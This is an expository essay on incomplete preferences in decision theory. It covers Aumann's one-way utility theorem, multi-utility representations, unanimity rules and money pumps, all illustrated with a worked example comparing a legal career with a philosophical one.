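# Incomplete preferences as sets of utility functions, and the agent that moves only on unanimous improvement

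## What does it mean to have no preference between two options?

In decision theory and economics, an agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. The standard theory of rational choice assumes that an agent can rank any two options, and it represents the whole ranking with a single utility function. Doubts about the assumption are as old as the theory. Aumann (1962) dropped it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley treated agents whose beliefs are too vague for one probability distribution, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, gave conditions under which a set of utility functions can replace the single one. Bewley also proposed the inertia rule, under which such an agent keeps what it has unless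 it strictly prefers something on offer. Whether an agent that follows this rule is coherent depends largely on what "coherent" means.

### The preference relation and its axioms

Accounts of preference usually start with a set of options and one relation on it, "at least as good as", written ≽. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) derives the other notions from this relation. An agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. It is indifferent between them, written X ~ Y, when both hold. That leaves the case in which neither holds.

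Completeness rules out this last case by requiring that, for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. Transitivity requires that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Acyclicity is weaker and forbids only a closed chain of strict preferences, X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ ≻ X₁. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example of preferences that are acyclic but not transitive. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can tell one from three and likes three better. The drinker is therefore indifferent at each step but strictly prefers three lumps to one, which violates transitivity without creating a cycle. Transitivity also doesn't imply completeness, because an agent can be transitive wherever it has a view and still have no view on many pairs.

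Two further axioms concern lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a known probability for each. Write pX + (1−p)Z for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. Independence requires that, for any p strictly between 0 and 1, X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z. In other words, mixing the same third option into both sides in the same proportion should not change their ranking. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that few people's tastes obey such a rule for mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar. The rule is more plausible for lotteries, because only one outcome occurs and so Z cannot change what X is like. Continuity requires that if pX + (1−p)Y ≻ Z for every p above zero, however small, then Y ≽ Z. This excludes an agent who values one good so much more than another that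 even the smallest chance of getting it always determines the agent's preference.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive, independent and continuous, then some function u gives each outcome a number, and the agent ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. That is, X ≽ Y exactly when Σ p(o)u(o), summed over all outcomes o, is at least as large for X as for Y. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the four axioms. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale. Completeness is indispensable because one of any two real numbers is at least as large as the other, so ranking lotteries by a single number makes every pair comparable.

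McCarthy and colleagues recall that von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded the theory, thought it "very dubious" whether it was appropriate to treat the completeness axiom as valid. Aumann thought all the axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of real people, but he found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

### The small-improvement test

An agent with a preference gap, meaning no view on how two options compare, can look just like an indifferent agent from the outside. It may take either option or toss a coin. Gustafsson observes that relabelling all of an expected utility maximizer's indifferences as gaps would change nothing about its practical situation. The distinction matters only if something else separates the two attitudes.

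The usual way to tell a preferential gap from indifference is to add a small bonus to one option. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) asks the reader to imagine a particular career as a corporate lawyer and another as a philosopher, with the details filled in so that neither seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the legal career better than it was, but it does not seem to follow that it is now better than the philosophical one. If the chooser had been indifferent at the start, this would follow, because law-plus-$1,000 ≻ law and law ~ philosophy give law-plus-$1,000 ≻ philosophy by transitivity. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that survives a small improvement or worsening of one option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at this argument in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version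 in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

The test assumes transitivity, so someone who rejects transitivity can avoid its conclusion. The coffee drinker above is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, so a small change fails to settle the choice there too, even though there is no gap. But that case depends on a difference too small to taste, while the lawyer notices the $1,000 and wants it.

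The running example has four options: A is the legal career, A+ is the same career with a raise, A- is the same career with a pay cut, and B is the career in philosophy. Two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, score these options. u₁ can be read as giving most weight to how interesting the work is and u₂ as giving most weight to security, while both give some weight to salary.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
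| A- | 0 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 3 |
| A+ | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the agent holds X to be at least as good as Y exactly when X scores at least as high as Y on both functions. Then A+ ≻ A ≻ A-. B scores highest on u₁ and lowest on u₂, so the agent has a preferential gap between B and each of the other three. A large enough change in salary closes the gap. If each further raise adds one point to both scores and each cut subtracts one, three raises bring A to (4, 6), and the agent prefers law. Two cuts bring A to (−1, 1), and the agent prefers philosophy.

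If these gaps are treated as indifference, then A+ ~ B and B ~ A, so by transitivity A+ ~ A. But A+ is A with a raise, and it scores one point higher on both functions. Keeping both transitivity and the preference for A+ over A requires a third attitude besides preference and indifference.

The agent can compare lotteries too if each function scores a lottery by the average score of its outcomes. An even chance of A+ or B scores (3, 2.5), and an even chance of A or B scores (2.5, 2), so the agent prefers the lottery that contains the raise, as independence requires. Its preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity, and violate only completeness.

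This has an odd consequence, though. Suppose a single coin toss settles both lotteries. On heads, the first gives A+ and the second gives B. On tails, the first gives B and the second gives A. The agent prefers the first lottery, even though it doesn't prefer the first lottery's outcome to the second's on either heads or tails. The philosopher Caspar Hare raised a similar puzzle in 2010, in which one lottery has a bonus added to both outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that one should take the lottery with the bonuses.

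### Are gaps rational?

The oldest defence of gaps in preference appeals to plural values. Mandler argues in *Economics without Preferences* that when goods provide different kinds of benefit, rather than different amounts of one benefit, people may be of several minds about a trade without being irrational. He adds that nineteenth-century economists could explain why an agent should be able to rank everything, because they thought the agent was comparing quantities of pleasure. Their successors dropped the psychology but kept the ranking, which left completeness without a justification. However, plural values don't produce gaps by themselves, since a brilliant career in one field is plainly better than a miserable one in another, even if the two involve very different values.

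A person can also lack a preference because the evidence is limited. Suppose a bet pays $100 if a new drug passes its trial, and the evidence supports any probability of success from 0.3 to 0.6. For someone who cares only about average winnings, the bet is worth somewhere between $30 and $60. They may have no preference between the bet and a sure $45, and raising the sure sum to $46 would not give them one. Bewley studied this kind of case, where the incompleteness is in the person's beliefs rather than their tastes. More evidence could close this gap, whereas the lawyer may already know everything relevant about both careers.

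A couple or a board that acts only by consent also has gaps in its preferences wherever its members disagree, even if each member can rank every option. In the four-option example, u₁ and u₂ could equally be two people's utility functions. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) give another reason to allow incomplete preferences in group decisions: the members may have complete preferences that the person deciding for them can identify only in part.

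The main reply is that the agent does have a preference in such cases but hasn't worked it out yet. Some cases are surely like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incompleteness that reflection would resolve in exactly one way from incompleteness that could be resolved in several ways, or in none. The dispute is over whether every apparent gap is of the first kind.

In an example from Chang, someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. Ignorance is hard to accept as the explanation, because she does not seem to be missing any fact about her own taste. Chang's example of a harder comparison is a hiring committee that reads everything two candidates have written, takes outside opinions, argues at length, and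 then concludes that neither has shown more philosophical talent. The members believe they have positive evidence for that conclusion. A sceptic can still insist that they are wrong, but would then have to explain why careful people make the same mistake so regularly.

In her more abstract argument, she raises and lowers one career's salary a dollar at a time. If there were no gaps, then at some salary that career would be exactly as good as its rival, and fifty cents more would make it better while fifty cents less would make it worse. That seems too fine a balance for a choice between careers. She acknowledges that the argument resembles the old puzzle about how many hairs make a man not bald, and philosophers such as John Broome attribute the apparent gaps to vagueness in the word "better".

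Gustafsson defends completeness against a different objection, that no finite mind could rank every pair of options. He takes a preference to be a disposition to arrive at a ranking if one were to compare the two, much as a calculator has a method for producing sums without storing them all. This answers the objection that there are too many pairs to rank, but it is a weaker reply when the agent's method itself returns no ranking. The agent in the four-option example has a complete method, but applying it to A and B shows that neither is at least as good as the other, and further calculation will not change the scores.

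Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) offer a more radical denial, based on language. *The Case for Comparability* argues that every comparative expression obeys a principle of comparability: if x and y are each at least as F as themselves, one of them is at least as F as the other. Without the principle, they contend, some inferences that seem manifestly valid would go unexplained. Their companion paper, *Consequences of Comparability*, draws conclusions from the principle about preference, credence and choice. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) resist those arguments of theirs that assume anything good is better than anything not good. Even if the linguistic thesis is right, the relation "scores at least as high on both functions" does not rank two options when each scores higher than the other on one function, whatever English word one uses for the relation. An agent or a committee can still act on that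 relation, and the thesis does not settle how it should act.

### Five senses of "coherent"

Much of the case against unusual preferences is that they might leave an agent worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. (The letters no longer refer to the careers above.) She starts with A, pays to swap it for C, pays again to swap C for B, and pays a third time to swap B for A. She ends up with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less.

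A money pump is a sequence of such offers, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with something worse than it could have kept. Gustafsson insists that the agent know in advance which offers are coming, because losing to a better-informed trader need not be a sign of irrationality.

A plan specifies what the agent will choose at each point it may reach. A plan is dominated when the agent prefers the result of another available plan. An agent that completes a money pump has followed a dominated plan, since refusing every trade would have been better. But an agent can also follow a dominated plan without being exploited. For example, a traveller does so if she buys a plain ticket knowing that the next counter sells the same ticket with a meal for the same price.

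With these notions in hand, "coherent" may mean any of five things:

1. The agent's strict preferences are acyclic.
2. The agent is immune to money pumps.
3. The agent never follows a dominated plan.
4. The agent's choice from a given set of options does not depend on the status quo, the option it keeps if it accepts no offer.
5. The agent maximizes one expected utility.

Acyclicity is a condition on preferences alone, and the four-option example meets it because the only strict preferences in it run from A+ down to A-. Avoiding every dominated plan is more demanding than avoiding every money pump, and perhaps too demanding. Gustafsson notes that even an agent with clearly rational preferences can miss a better sequence of choices when it faces an infinite series of offers, so he does not treat a dominated plan as proof of irrationality in itself. His larger aim is to use money pumps to argue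 for each axiom of expected utility. He claims to have compelling arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something that is almost a money pump for continuity.

Preferences with a gap cannot be those of an expected-utility maximizer. An agent with such a gap prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them, and no assignment of one number to each option can represent that pattern. These preferences do not fully determine the agent's choices, because it must still act where it has no preference, and the axioms do not specify what it does then.

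## What can a single utility function say about an incomplete ordering?

No single utility function can reproduce an ordering with gaps, but one can agree with the ordering on every pair of options that the ordering ranks. Aumann showed in 1962 that, under fairly weak conditions, some expected-utility function does this.

Aumann doubted that rationality requires a person to have complete preferences. Some choices are so hypothetical that she will never face them and may feel unable to give an honest answer. Others are too complex for intuition. In Aumann's example, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery that gives coffee with probability 75% and tea with probability 25%. She prefers the lottery if the odds are reversed, but is unwilling to name the exact odds at which she would switch. Standard theory implies that such odds exist. As the chance of coffee falls from 75% to 25%, the lottery's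 expected utility rises smoothly from below that of cocoa to above it, so at some point the two are equal.

### The theorem

Aumann assumed that the agent's preferences are transitive, that every option is at least as good as itself, and that independence holds. He replaced the usual continuity axiom with a weaker condition:

If pX + (1−p)Y ≻ Z for every p with 0 < p ≤ 1, then Z ≻ Y does not hold.

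The continuity axiom in the previous section has the same premise, but its conclusion is that Y ≽ Z. McCarthy and colleagues note that Aumann thought this too strong for his purposes. His own condition allows the agent to leave Y and Z unranked.

The two conditions differ for an agent that strictly prefers one lottery to another only when it scores higher on both u₁ and u₂. Let Z be an even chance of A- or B, which scores (2, 1.5), let Y be A+, which scores (2, 4), and let X be an even chance of A+ or B, which scores (3, 2.5). Any mixture of X and Y that contains some X beats Z on both functions. But Y only ties with Z on u₁, so the agent has no preference between Y and Z, which violates the stronger axiom but satisfies Aumann's.

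For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, the theorem says that there is a function u on outcomes whose expected value U has two properties:

- if X ≻ Y, then U(X) > U(Y);
- if X ~ Y, then U(X) = U(Y).

The implications run in one direction only. U(X) may exceed U(Y) because the agent prefers X, or because the function ranks a pair on which the agent has no view. Such a function is a one-way utility, which *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) calls an "Aumann utility".

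Ranking lotteries by U gives a completion of the original preferences: a complete ordering that keeps all the strict preferences and fills the gaps. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial ordering can be extended to a complete one. Under the conditions of Aumann's theorem, at least one such complete ordering ranks lotteries by expected utility.

### From preferences to a cone

The theorem has a geometric proof. With n possible outcomes, a lottery is a list of n probabilities. Subtracting lottery Y from lottery X gives a list of differences, d = X − Y, whose entries sum to zero. This list shows where probability moves when the agent trades Y for X. For example, moving a probability of 0.1 from A to A+ gives −0.1 for A, +0.1 for A+ and zero for everything else.

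Independence implies that the agent's view of a trade depends only on d. Suppose X − Y = V − W. Then X + W = V + Y, so an even mixture of X and W is the same lottery as an even mixture of V and Y. By independence, X ≽ Y holds exactly when ½X + ½W ≽ ½Y + ½W. Since the left-hand side equals ½V + ½Y, this is the same as ½V + ½Y ≽ ½W + ½Y, which, by independence again, holds exactly when V ≽ W.

The size of the difference doesn't matter either. Mixing X and Y with the same third lottery shrinks the difference between them but leaves the preference unchanged. By transitivity, if moves by d and by e are both improvements, so is a move by d + e, as long as d and e are small enough for the intermediate steps to be lotteries. The preferred differences therefore form a convex cone, a set closed under addition and under multiplication by positive numbers. McCarthy and colleagues set out the exact correspondence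 between such cones and orderings that satisfy independence, and credit Shapley and Baucells (1998) with first using it to study sets of utility functions. In the four-option example, the differences form a three-dimensional space, and the cone of preferred differences is a wedge between two planes, one for u₁ and one for u₂.

A utility function u assigns each difference d a gain or loss, Σ u(o)d(o), summed over the outcomes o. The differences with zero gain form a plane through the origin (a hyperplane in more than three dimensions). Finding a one-way utility therefore means finding a plane with every strictly preferred difference on its positive side and none on the plane itself.

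The separating hyperplane theorem provides a utility function for each strictly preferred difference d. By the theorem, if a point lies outside a closed convex cone, some plane through the origin has that point strictly on one side and the whole cone on the other, though the cone may touch the plane. Let C be the cone of strictly preferred differences together with all their limits. The reverse move, −d, lies outside C. It is not strictly preferred, because d is, and Aumann's continuity condition prevents it from being a limit of strictly preferred differences. So some utility function assigns a loss to −d, and therefore a gain to d, without assigning a loss to anything in C.

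That function was chosen for one particular d and may assign zero to some other strictly preferred difference. But the space has finitely many dimensions, so among the functions that assign no loss to anything in C, we can choose finitely many whose linear combinations include all the rest. If the sum of these chosen functions assigned no gain to some strictly preferred d, each of them would assign it zero, and so would every linear combination of them. This contradicts the separating hyperplane theorem, which gave us a function that assigns d a gain. The sum therefore assigns a gain to every strictly preferred difference, so it is a one-way utility.

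Theorem B, a further result in Aumann's paper, was false as stated. Aumann published a correction in 1964 and showed that the theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the ordering, or if the continuity condition is strengthened. The argument above does not rely on the theorem.

### Why continuity is needed

Suppose an agent ranks careers by u₁, which gives most weight to interest, and uses u₂ only to break ties. This ordering is called lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. It is transitive and complete, and it satisfies independence. Options with the same scores on both functions count as equally good.

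Let M be an even chance of A- or B. M scores (2, 1.5) and A+ scores (2, 4), so the agent prefers A+ to M on the tie-break. A lottery that gives B with probability p and M otherwise scores 2 + 2p on u₁, which is more than A+'s 2, so the agent prefers the lottery to A+ however small p is. Aumann's condition then requires that the agent not prefer A+ to M, so the agent's preferences violate it.

No one-way utility exists for this agent. If one did, pU(B) + (1−p)U(M) would exceed U(A+) for every p above zero, and letting p shrink towards zero would give U(M) ≥ U(A+). But the agent prefers A+ to M, so U(A+) must exceed U(M). Giving u₁ a very large weight does not help. With weights of 0.999 and 0.001, A+ scores 2.002, while M with a one-in-a-thousand chance of B mixed in scores about 2.0015, so the function ranks A+ above the mixture even though the agent prefers the mixture.

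The same reasoning applies to any ordering that violates the condition. With finitely many outcomes, then, a transitive ordering that satisfies independence has a one-way utility if and only if it meets Aumann's condition. Without continuity, a list of numbers compared in order of priority replaces the single number in the expected utility theorem. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) credits Hausner and Wendel with working this out in 1952.

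### Infinitely many outcomes

With infinitely many outcomes, the space of differences can have infinitely many dimensions, and a finite number of functions may no longer generate the rest. McCarthy and colleagues prove that a one-way utility still exists if the number of dimensions is countable and the ordering satisfies the stronger continuity axiom. This covers lotteries that each have finitely many possible prizes from a countable set, such as the whole numbers.

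Aumann showed that his condition is not enough when the number of dimensions is uncountable. McCarthy and colleagues strengthen this result by constructing an ordering that a set of utility functions describes exactly but that has no one-way utility. The ordering contains an uncountable chain of options, each strictly worse than all those before it. A one-way utility would have to leave an interval between the values of each option and the next. These intervals would not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction, but there are only countably many fractions.

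Dubra and colleagues proved a positive result that covers, for example, all lotteries over amounts of money between zero and a million dollars. Their continuity axiom requires preferences to hold in the limit even when both lotteries vary: if Xₙ ≽ Yₙ for every n, and Xₙ and Yₙ converge to X and Y, then X ≽ Y. McCarthy and colleagues report that this guarantees a one-way utility function that ranks lotteries by expected utility.

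### What the function leaves out

In the four-option example, any weighted average of u₁ and u₂ is a one-way utility if both weights are positive. There are no others, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. The function u₁ alone doesn't qualify, because it gives A+ and M the same value although A+ is better on u₂. The table shows four of these averages.

| Weight on u₁ | Weight on u₂ | A- | A | A+ | B | Position of B |
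|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 1.3 | Below A- |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.9 | Between A- and A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Between A and A+ |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.7 | Above A+ |

All four utility functions rank A+ above A and A above A-, as the agent does. Each puts B in a different place in that order, but the agent doesn't rank B against A+, A or A-.

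A single row doesn't show where the gaps are. With equal weights, A+ is worth half a point more than B and one point more than A, but the agent prefers A+ only to A. The size of a difference in utility doesn't distinguish gaps from preferences either. In the last row, B is worth 1.5 more than A+, where there is a gap, and A+ is worth only 1 more than A, where there is a preference. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, A and B are both worth 2.2, which looks like indifference. The numbers in any row would fit an agent with complete preferences equally well.

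Evren concludes that a one-way utility is of limited use for identifying which alternatives the agent is undecided about, or all those it might choose. Recovering the ordering itself requires a set of functions, as in Dubra and colleagues' theorem.

### Choosing by a one-way utility

A one-way utility is much more useful to an agent that only needs to choose. If the agent picks the available option with the highest U, it never picks an option when it strictly prefers another one on offer, because the preferred option would have a higher U. Evren, following Aumann, treats this as the main merit of the representation. The argument uses only the first property in the theorem, that U rises with every strict preference.

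When the options are A, A+ and B, an agent that uses equal weights takes A+, and an agent that uses weights of 0.9 and 0.1 takes B. Neither agent takes A, which would be a mistake under the original preferences because A+ is available.

Maximizing a one-way utility can also exclude options that the original preferences would permit. Suppose the agent can choose A+, B, or a lottery with an even chance of A or B, which scores (2.5, 2). It strictly prefers neither A+ nor B to the lottery. Yet no one-way utility selects the lottery. An even chance of A+ or B scores (3, 2.5), which is better on both functions, so any weighted average of the functions must value either A+ or B above the lottery. Evren considers a refined standard of rational choice that excludes the lottery in such cases. The refinement is easy to accept if the agent is free to toss a coin between A+ and B. If it must pick one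 of the three options, the better mixture is unavailable, and it is less clear what is wrong with choosing the lottery.

The guarantee also depends on the agent using the same function throughout. An agent that holds A+ and uses weights of 0.9 and 0.1 will exchange it for B. If it then changes to weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it will exchange B for A, and it ends up with the career it started with minus the raise. Each exchange increases some one-way utility, but no single one-way utility increases in both exchanges.

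The original preferences require only that both weights be positive, so they do not determine which function the agent should keep to. The cocoa drinker is in the same position, since any utility function she adopted would fix the chance of coffee at which she switches from cocoa to the lottery. She has said only that this chance is somewhere between 25% and 75%, and many functions are consistent with that. Having an exact figure may have advantages, but her preferences do not determine which one she should adopt.

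## When is an incomplete ordering exactly a set of utility functions?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested in 1944 that a theory without completeness would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they never published the details. Aumann guessed at what they had in mind but could not see how to work it out. Dubra and colleagues worked it out in a paper whose final version appeared in 2004.

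A set U of utility functions is a multi-utility representation of an agent's preferences over lotteries when the following holds for all lotteries X and Y:

X ≽ Y exactly when every u in U has at least as high an expected value under X as under Y.

This condition also determines the agent's other attitudes. The agent strictly prefers X to Y when X scores at least as high as Y on every function and higher on at least one. It is indifferent when the two score the same on every function, and it has a preference gap when X scores higher on one function and Y on another. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), which applies the model to group decisions, describes an agent with such a gap as reserving judgment.

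### The theorem and its proof

If every lottery is at least as good as itself and preferences are transitive, the theorem gives them a multi-utility representation if and only if they satisfy independence and Dubra and colleagues' continuity axiom, which requires preferences to persist in the limit even when both lotteries vary. In *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) also credit Shapley and Baucells with the result for finitely many outcomes. Dubra and colleagues' version also covers infinite compact sets of outcomes, such as all amounts of money between zero and a million dollars.

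Any set of utility functions produces preferences that satisfy the axioms, which is easy to check. It is harder to start from the preferences and find the functions. Let K be the cone of differences X − Y for which X ≽ Y, with indifferences included this time. By independence, X ≽ Y holds exactly when X − Y belongs to K. The differences to which a utility function assigns a nonnegative value form a half-space. A closed convex cone is the intersection of all the half-spaces that contain it, so if K is closed, the utility functions corresponding to those half-spaces determine it completely.

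Let U contain every function that is nonnegative on K. If X ≽ Y, then X scores at least as high as Y on every function in U. If X ≽ Y fails, then X − Y lies outside K, and the separating hyperplane theorem gives a function that is negative at X − Y but nonnegative on K. This function belongs to U, and X scores lower than Y on it. Aumann's theorem needed a single function that works for every strict preference, but here each failure of X ≽ Y can have its own function.

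The delicate step is to show that K is closed. A sequence in K might converge even though the two lotteries in each difference get closer together and the multipliers on those differences grow without bound. Dubra and colleagues rule this out by cancelling whatever probability the two lotteries share, which leaves a multiple of the difference between two lotteries with no outcome in common. Such lotteries cannot be close together, so the multipliers stay bounded. Compactness then gives a subsequence in which the multipliers and both lotteries converge, and the continuity axiom puts the limit in K.

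### How many functions are there?

In the four-option example, this construction returns every combination of u₁ and u₂ with non-negative weights, plus any constant. The uniqueness theorem of Dubra and colleagues explains why the functions beyond u₁ and u₂ don't change the preferences represented. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone once all the constant functions are included in each set. We can therefore shift any function by a constant, rescale each function by its own positive factor, or add mixtures and limits of functions already in the set. For a set with one member, this reduces to the usual freedom to choose a zero and a unit.

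Adding the average of u₁ and u₂ (the equal-weights row in the earlier table) to the set leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. If one lottery scores at least as high as another on both u₁ and u₂, it also does so on their average, so adding the average never removes a preference. It never creates one either, because u₁ and u₂ are still in the set. Replacing u₂ with the average, however, can create a preference. Philosophy (B) beats law (A) by 4 to 1 on u₁ and by 2.5 to 2 on the average, so the agent would now prefer philosophy to law, where before it had a gap.

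The uniqueness theorem limits how far we can read the functions as inner voices or subagents, each with its own complete preferences. Suppose the agent used a majority vote to fill the gap in its preferences between A+ and B. With u₁, u₂ and their average as voters, A+ wins by two to one. If we replace the average with the mixture that gives u₁ a weight of 0.9, B wins by two to one, even though both sets of voters represent the same preferences. Adding the utilities has a similar problem. A+ beats B by 6 to 5 on the sum of u₁ and u₂, but if we multiply u₁ by ten, B wins by 41 to 24.

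The preferences do determine the functions at the edges of the cone, here u₁ and u₂, up to the choice of zero and unit. Even these need not correspond to separate parts of a mind, since adding a third member whose utility function is the average of u₁ and u₂ doesn't change the unanimous preferences of a committee of two. The cone can also have infinitely many edges. If an agent's only view about money is that more is better, its set contains every function that never falls as money increases. It ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if, for every sum, the first offers at least as good a chance of reaching that sum.

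A property of the agent's overall preferences may also not hold for the individual utility functions. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) extends this kind of theorem to uncertainty about quantum states. In that setting, an agent's overall preferences can meet a condition on how it ranks outcomes in different states even if some of the utility functions do not, so the paper has to impose the stronger condition on the functions directly.

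### Two meanings of unanimity

Let M again be an even chance of A- or B. M scores (2, 1.5) and A+ scores (2, 4). Under the theorem, the agent prefers A+ to M because A+ scores no lower on either function and higher on u₂. Call this rule weak unanimity. Strict unanimity requires a higher score on every function, so the tie on u₁ would leave the agent with no preference.

The two rules satisfy different continuity axioms. Strict unanimity over u₁ and u₂ is stable under small changes, because if X beats Y on both functions, so does every lottery close enough to X. Weak unanimity lacks this stability. Mixing even the slightest chance of A- into A+ lowers its score on u₁ below 2, so the agent no longer prefers it to M. However, weak unanimity is preserved under limits, but strict unanimity is not. Under strict unanimity, mixtures of A+ and B beat M, but A+ alone does not.

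Evren notes that preferences of the kind he studies cannot be stable in both ways if they include both a strict preference and a gap. If they do include both, then by independence we can find lotteries with X ≻ Y and a gap between Y and Z. Suppose we move from X to Z by mixing in more and more of Z, and call the last mixture that is at least as good as Y W. This last mixture exists because preferences survive limits. The agent cannot strictly prefer W to Y, because then it would also prefer mixtures slightly further along to Y. So W ~ Y, and therefore X ≻ W. Since W is a mixture of X and Z, independence gives X ≻ Z and W ≻ Z. It follows that Y ≻ Z, which contradicts the gap.

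Evren therefore assumes stability under small changes instead of closure under limits. Together with independence and a further continuity axiom for indifference, this gives a compact set of utility functions. Every function in the set assigns a higher value to a strictly preferred option and equal values to indifferent options.

Compactness matters here because weakly unanimous preferences can also be represented by a set of functions that all rise with every strict preference. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) constructs such a set by taking one of these functions and adding positive multiples of it to each function in the original set. In the four-option example, all the averages of u₁ and u₂ with two positive weights form such a set. A+ beats M on every one of them, so the agent's preference is strictly unanimous over the averages but only weakly unanimous over u₁ and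 u₂. The set of averages is not compact, however, because it comes arbitrarily close to u₁ and u₂ without including them.

Evren's main concern is how to find everything the agent might choose. If the set of utility functions is compact and of the kind he describes, and the agent can choose any mixture of the available lotteries, then a lottery has no strictly better alternative exactly when it maximizes one of the functions. This equivalence can fail under weak unanimity. An agent that maximizes u₁ alone might take M when A+ is available. If we exclude u₁ to prevent this, we can lose acceptable choices. Suppose the available lotteries' scores fill a disc, with u₁ on the horizontal axis and u₂ on the vertical. The lottery at the rightmost point has the highest score on u₁, so nothing beats it, but it does not maximize any average that gives u₂ positive weight.

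For this reason, Evren compares his representation to several selves, each corresponding to a way the person might actually choose. He compares Dubra and colleagues' representation to a coalition of different people who act by consent. The coalition reading fits an agent that refuses any trade that would lower any of its utility functions.

### Representation without lotteries

If the agent only ranks options and does not need to compare lotteries, the result is much simpler. Any reflexive and transitive ordering, on any set of options, has a multi-utility representation. For each option z, define a function that gives a score of 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. In the four-option example, the functions are:

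| Option | At least as good as A- | At least as good as A | At least as good as A+ | At least as good as B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A- | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A+ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose x ≽ y. Whenever y ≽ z, transitivity gives x ≽ z, so x scores at least as high as y on every function. Conversely, suppose x scores at least as high as y on every function. Since y ≽ y, y scores 1 on its own function, so x must too, which means x ≽ y. The proof uses neither continuity nor independence. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) credits Vladimir Levin with introducing this kind of representation, and Evren and Ok with proving that every such ordering has one.

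Usually fewer functions are enough. *A new approach on distributed systems* (2023) notes that if every function must give a strictly preferred option a higher value, the smallest number that works is the dimension of the ordering. This is the smallest number of complete orderings whose shared preferences are exactly those of the original ordering. For the four options the dimension is two, with one ordering that puts B above A+ and another that puts B below A-.

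However, a set with several functions does not show that an agent's preferences have gaps. *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (2024) points out that even a complete ordering that no single utility function represents has a multi-utility representation. An example is the lexicographic ordering of all points in a square, which compares points first by how far right they are and then, if they tie, by height.

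In *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, Aryal (2025) recovers the cone without lotteries by treating each favourable exchange of one option for another as a direction and adding these directions together. With finitely many options, the resulting cone is always closed, so no continuity axiom is needed. For the four careers, the compatible functions are all those that score A+ at least as high as A and A at least as high as A-, whatever score they give B.

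That freedom comes from leaving out lotteries. If we raise B's score on u₁ from 4 to 100, the ordering of the four careers doesn't change, because B was already at the top. Only preferences over lotteries can distinguish the new agent from the original one. For example, suppose a lottery gives B with probability 0.1 and A- otherwise. On the original functions, the lottery scores (0.4, 1.9) and A scores (1, 3), so the agent prefers A. After the change, the lottery scores 10 on u₁, so the agent has a gap between the lottery and A.

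### Infinitely many outcomes

The lottery theorem does not extend to every infinite case. The continuity axiom from the opening section requires that Y ≽ Z whenever pX + (1−p)Y ≻ Z for every p above zero. Any preferences with a multi-utility representation satisfy it. McCarthy and colleagues prove that this axiom and independence together guarantee such a representation when the space of differences has countably many dimensions. But whenever the number of dimensions is uncountable, some ordering satisfies both axioms and has no such representation. The axiom only covers limits along straight lines. With uncountably many dimensions, a cone can contain all such limits without being closed, and then there may be a point outside the cone that no plane can separate from it.

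They offer one repair, which restricts how many magnitudes of preference there can be. Here, the preference for X over Y weakly dominates the preference for S over T if, for some probability p strictly between 0 and 1, a p chance of X and otherwise T is at least as good as a p chance of Y and otherwise S. Roughly, this means the step from T to S is at most finitely many times as large as the step from Y to X. If there is a countable list of preferences such that each preference the agent has is weakly dominated by some preference on the list, then the axiom above and independence together guarantee a representation.

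A stronger continuity axiom might also guarantee that a representation exists. McCarthy and colleagues show that a representation can fail to exist even if, for every lottery, the set of lotteries at least as good as it and the set of lotteries at most as good as it are both closed. They leave open whether a representation must exist if the set of pairs (X, Y) with X ≽ Y is closed.

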